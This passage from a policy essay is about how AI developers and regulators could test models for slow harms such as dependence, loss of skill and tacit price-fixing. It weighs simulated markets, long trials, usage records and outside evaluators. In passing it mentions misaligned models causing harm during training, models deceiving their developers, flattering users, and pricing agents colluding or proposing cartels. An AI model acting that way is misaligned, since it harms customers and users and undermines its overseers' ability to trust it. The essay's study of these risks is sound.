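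Release may also no longer be the moment that matters most for sudden harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a capable misaligned model can already do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, developers should run some of their most urgent tests earlier. Millions of people would still start using the model at release, so that remains a natural time to check whether it flatters them or makes them dependent.

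### Safety outside the model

A more fundamental objection is that no number of testers could find these harms by testing a model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that with a few exceptions it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it.

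Their clearest example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might only tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to click. The danger is in the linked web page, which the model writing the email has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

The argument seems to apply even more strongly to slow harm. A tool that summarises patients' records might give one doctor more time to think and lead another to think less. Two pricing agents built on the same model may keep prices high together, while either would compete normally against an agent built on a different model. In both cases the same model can lead to different outcomes, so no score for the model alone could predict which will occur.

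Ziosi and colleagues describe several limits of model tests as a measure of risk. Older industries state risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which show that a harm is possible but leave out much of what determines its likelihood. Most tests also examine one model in isolation, although many harms appear only after other companies have built the model into their products. More realistic tests tend to be slow and expensive.

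But this argument also applies to harms already on the present list. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, the best-established item on it. They use bioweapons as an example, pointing out that an attacker's hardest steps are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result, and that most questions along the way are about ordinary biology. Anyone who cites them to exclude slow harms has to explain why the same argument doesn't exclude bioweapons.

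They also exclude one slow harm from their argument. They write that studying the models does make sense when people rely too much on flawed models for legal or medical advice, because the model's error rate is part of the harm whatever the user's circumstances. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, makes the broader point that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that blanket rules for either don't help.

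Tests for acute dangers also have validity problems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If developers could use only tests that reliably predicted real harm, they would have very few.

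A test can still be useful as a warning without predicting how much harm will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to track attackers' new capabilities so that others can prepare defences. Barnett and Thiergart, who worry mostly about catastrophes, think evaluations can also give early warning of which jobs AI is likely to automate.

The objection holds only as a matter of degree, since threat models for slow harms are less detailed. Nobody knows much about how a model's tone of voice might affect a lonely user's life two years later, and finding out requires studying users as well as the model.

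### Four ways to extend the tests

The time between releases limits what a developer can learn before the next one. Anthropic published the system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The thresholds in the table illustrate what a rule could look like, and no company is known to have adopted them.

| Method | What it can establish | How long it takes | Who holds the data | A threshold that could follow |
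|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated markets | Whether agents fix prices, ruin one another or overcharge simulated customers | Days or weeks, once someone has built the market | The developer or an outside tester | Delay the release if customers pay at least 10 percent more than with a fixed reference model |
| Long randomised trials | Whether a model or feature causes a change in people's skills, opinions or dependence | A month to a year | The researchers, often together with the developer | Redesign a feature if its users do worse than the comparison group by a set amount |
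| Usage records | How many users show a worrying pattern, and whether the number is rising | Days to months after release | The developer and the companies that build products on its model | Retrain or withdraw the model if the share of affected users doubles within three months |
| Economic and social indicators | Whether jobs, prices or professional skills are changing across a society | Months to years | Statistics offices, regulators, hospitals and schools | Open a public inquiry if an indicator crosses a set level |

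**Simulated markets** are the only one of these methods that fits easily between two releases. They can also be fairly cheap. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that ran agents built on nine models through 21,730 attempts at benchmark tasks for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. Simulating a year in a market would cost more than a short task. The cost also depends heavily on the software around the agent, which in one comparison made a 33-fold difference on identical tasks.

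In such a test, a developer could put the new model and a reference model into the same market and compare the results, without having to predict real grocery prices. The comparison is worthwhile because the choice of model made such a large difference in the simulated price wars. The threshold would have two weaknesses. A developer could train its model to do well in that particular market, and it couldn't include its rivals' unreleased models in the test.

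**Long randomised trials** come closest to showing that a model causes a slow harm, but small effects require many people. Suppose researchers want to detect a change of 1 point on a 100-point scale of dependence, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, a common rule of thumb gives

16 × 20² / 1² = 6,400 people in each group.

If 72 percent of participants drop out, as happened between Anthropic's two surveys, the researchers have to recruit about 22,900 people for each group. By the time they have a result, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

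Testing a feature instead of a model would help, since long-term memory or a friendly voice can outlast many models. A developer that releases a feature in stages could also choose at random who gets it first and compare those users with the ones still waiting. This wouldn't require a separate trial, but the comparison would last only as long as the developer kept people waiting, and some of them would use a rival's product in the meantime.

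Usage records show what real people do, and they can cover long periods. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that judging an account that has made hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. They were writing about catching criminals, but the same is true of dependence. Evaluators can see from a year of requests, but not from a single one, that someone has started to ask for advice about every decision.

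The records have large gaps, however. Ziosi and colleagues divide the information into where companies use a model, how people use the resulting products, and what harm follows. Some developers publish anonymised statistics on the first two, but disclosure is limited, and companies that build applications collect data inconsistently. Databases of harm depend on voluntary reports, so they contain the incidents that attracted attention and may miss more serious or more common ones. Even if privacy were not a concern, a developer couldn't tell from its usage data whether a user who talks to its chatbot every evening has stopped calling her sister.

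A threshold based on usage would be fairly easy to state. A rule could require OpenAI to investigate if the share of weekly users showing signs of heightened emotional attachment rose from the company's earlier estimate of 0.15 percent to 0.2 percent, and to withdraw or retrain the model if it reached 0.3 percent. The share might rise for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a hard winter, so a developer would want to check whether users of an older model had changed in the same way.

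Economic and social indicators measure something close to the harm itself, but they are the hardest to trace to a particular model. If translators' wages fall by a fifth, the cause could be one company's model, a dozen companies' models together, or a drop in international trade. Blocking one developer's release on that evidence would be unreasonable, and the figures would come too late anyway. They are more useful to a government deciding when to retrain workers or change a law.

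The methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Suppose usage records show that people who switch on long-term memory ask for advice more and more often. The feature may appeal more to people who were already lonely, so a trial could switch it on for a random half of volunteers to test whether it causes the increase. If it does, testers can look for the behaviour responsible, perhaps the model's habit of bringing up users' old troubles. Once this slow work is done, they can check every later model for that behaviour in a few days.

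### Better-placed authorities

Even where these methods work, a developer may be the wrong organisation to apply them. If AI agents were keeping grocery prices high, the developer could see at most what its own agents did. A competition authority can often demand records from every supermarket, compare towns where shops use such agents with towns where they don't, and order a remedy. A health regulator can require hospitals to let doctors practise without AI. Neither authority has to limit itself to frontier models, so both could look at specialised tools like the one the Polish endoscopists used.

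For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend putting most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, can catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. For slow harms, the equivalent defences would be workplace rules, professional exams and consumer law.

The authorities have limits too. They can act only on harms that the law covers, and it may not cover tacit collusion. They usually examine a model after its release, when firms have already reorganised their work around it. Each authority may also see only part of the problem. A chatbot that gives health advice, recommends insurance and helps with homework could fall under three regulators, but a user's growing dependence on it might be outside the remit of all three.

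Ziosi and colleagues describe a related difficulty in the supply chain. Companies combine and adapt one another's models, but there is no standard way to record who depends on whom or who is responsible for which part. This leaves blind spots where one company's product connects to another's. An authority that finds a fault in a hospital's software may not know which model the software uses or which other hospitals use that model.

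So even if the authorities make the decisions, they need information from developers. A developer could give them its test results, a summary of how people use the model and advance notice of important new abilities. Reporting these would be a much lighter duty than deciding how many lost jobs or missed polyps are too many.

### Outside evaluators

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the developers they helped evaluate.

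Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give it voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that wanted to study a new kind of harm would therefore need the developer's consent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that letting developers choose and pay their assessors favours fast, quantitative methods over slower studies of people and institutions. That would push outside testing towards the short list of harms even if nobody decided to exclude slow ones.

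Access has improved in some respects. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Customer data remains off limits, so METR's staff could use this access to check whether a model deceives its developers, but not to count the users who have come to depend on it.

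Nobody has settled how to pay for this work either. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that evaluators need a viable business model. Public money would make them less dependent on developers, but governments have their own priorities. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes a voluntary American framework from June 2026 under which the government can test frontier models. The framework's stated aims are secure innovation and cybersecurity, so it adds most to the kind of testing that developers already do.

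### Before release, afterwards, or neither

Testing before release suits harms that the model's own behaviour reveals within days. Monitoring suits harms that depend on how people use the model over time but show up in records that somebody keeps. Some harms fit neither method.

| Best approach | Harms | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; deception and sabotage, which developers also need to test for during training; flattery; encouraging dependence; open price-fixing | Developers, with outside evaluators who can publish what they find |
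| Monitor after release | Growing dependence; loss of skill; lasting shifts in opinion; high prices without an agreement | Health, education, consumer and competition authorities, using data from developers and the firms that use AI |
| Neither | Falling wages across a profession; concentration of wealth and power; people's loss of influence over institutions | Legislatures, statistics offices and labour authorities |

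Dependence appears in two rows because a tester can check before release whether a model encourages it, but only monitoring can show whether users become dependent. Similarly, a simulation can reveal price-fixing when an agent proposes a cartel by email. Agents that settle on a high price without communicating are harder to judge in a simulation because a real market has a different mix of models, so a competition authority would have to look at actual prices.

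The harms in the last row are no less important, but they depend on many models at once and on tax law, ownership and politics, so evaluators would learn little about them from testing one model or studying its usage records. A developer can report that a new model can do most of an accountant's work, but it would be strange to let the developer decide whether society should have fewer accountants. Holding back one model would also achieve little if three rivals could do the same job.

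This division partly addresses the case for prioritising sudden harms, because developers could still spend most of their limited time before release on weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment, and add only the slow harms that show up quickly in behaviour. But it leaves a great deal to authorities that may lack the staff or the data. If they do nothing, the harms in the middle row will remain as neglected as before.

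### What a long list does to a promise

A longer list could weaken the promises in a safety framework, because each added test brings another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each test that can delay a release has a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless model, and the tests are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm for a harmless model is 19 percent with four tests and 64 percent with twenty. A company that had to delay nearly two-thirds of its harmless models would soon look for ways to relax its thresholds, possibly including the one for bioweapons.

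It could make each test stricter about what counts as an alarm. If the chance of a false alarm fell to 1 percent per test, twenty tests would together produce at least one false alarm in about 18 percent of cases, roughly the same as the original four. But the stricter tests would also miss more harmful models.

Long lists also encourage superficial work. A developer with three weeks to cover thirty subjects will be tempted to write a short questionnaire for each. In the November 2026 post that Ryan quotes, Anthropic concedes that calling a model safer than its predecessor only means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". Cohere and NVIDIA, the companies with the most inclusive lists in METR's comparison, had no capability thresholds.

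The objection about politics is harder to answer. To test for populist rhetoric or weakened human agency, a company has to decide what those words mean. If it then trains its model to score well, it applies its definitions to hundreds of millions of conversations. Voters who dislike the result, such as how a chatbot discusses immigration, can't vote out the team that wrote the test. Ziosi and colleagues report concerns that companies' choice of values may reflect their profit motives and the limited diversity of their staff.

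Some of this trouble comes from assuming that every harm on a list needs the same consequence. A developer could let a few tests stop a release and set smaller, fixed responses for the rest. A poor result on dependence might require a second test, a delay to one feature or a notice to the consumer authority. A false alarm would then take days of work to resolve instead of stopping a launch, and the developer would have less reason to weaken its thresholds for weapons.

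The smaller responses would need outside pressure, since companies have dropped voluntary reports on bias and the environment before. A law could specify what developers must report and in what form. Standard methods would make it harder to satisfy the requirement with a questionnaire, although a poor standard could force every company to run the same bad test.

A company that leaves a harm off the list is still involved in politics, because its model will still discuss immigration and either encourage or discourage reliance on it. OpenAI has made human agency one of the values in its Model Spec, so it has taken a position whether or not it measures the result. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to let the public, or panels drawn from several affected groups, help decide how much risk is acceptable. Test writers would still have some influence through their choice of questions and scoring,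 and they would need to publish both. But a developer could report how often its model sides with users in a quarrel and let others decide what rate is acceptable.
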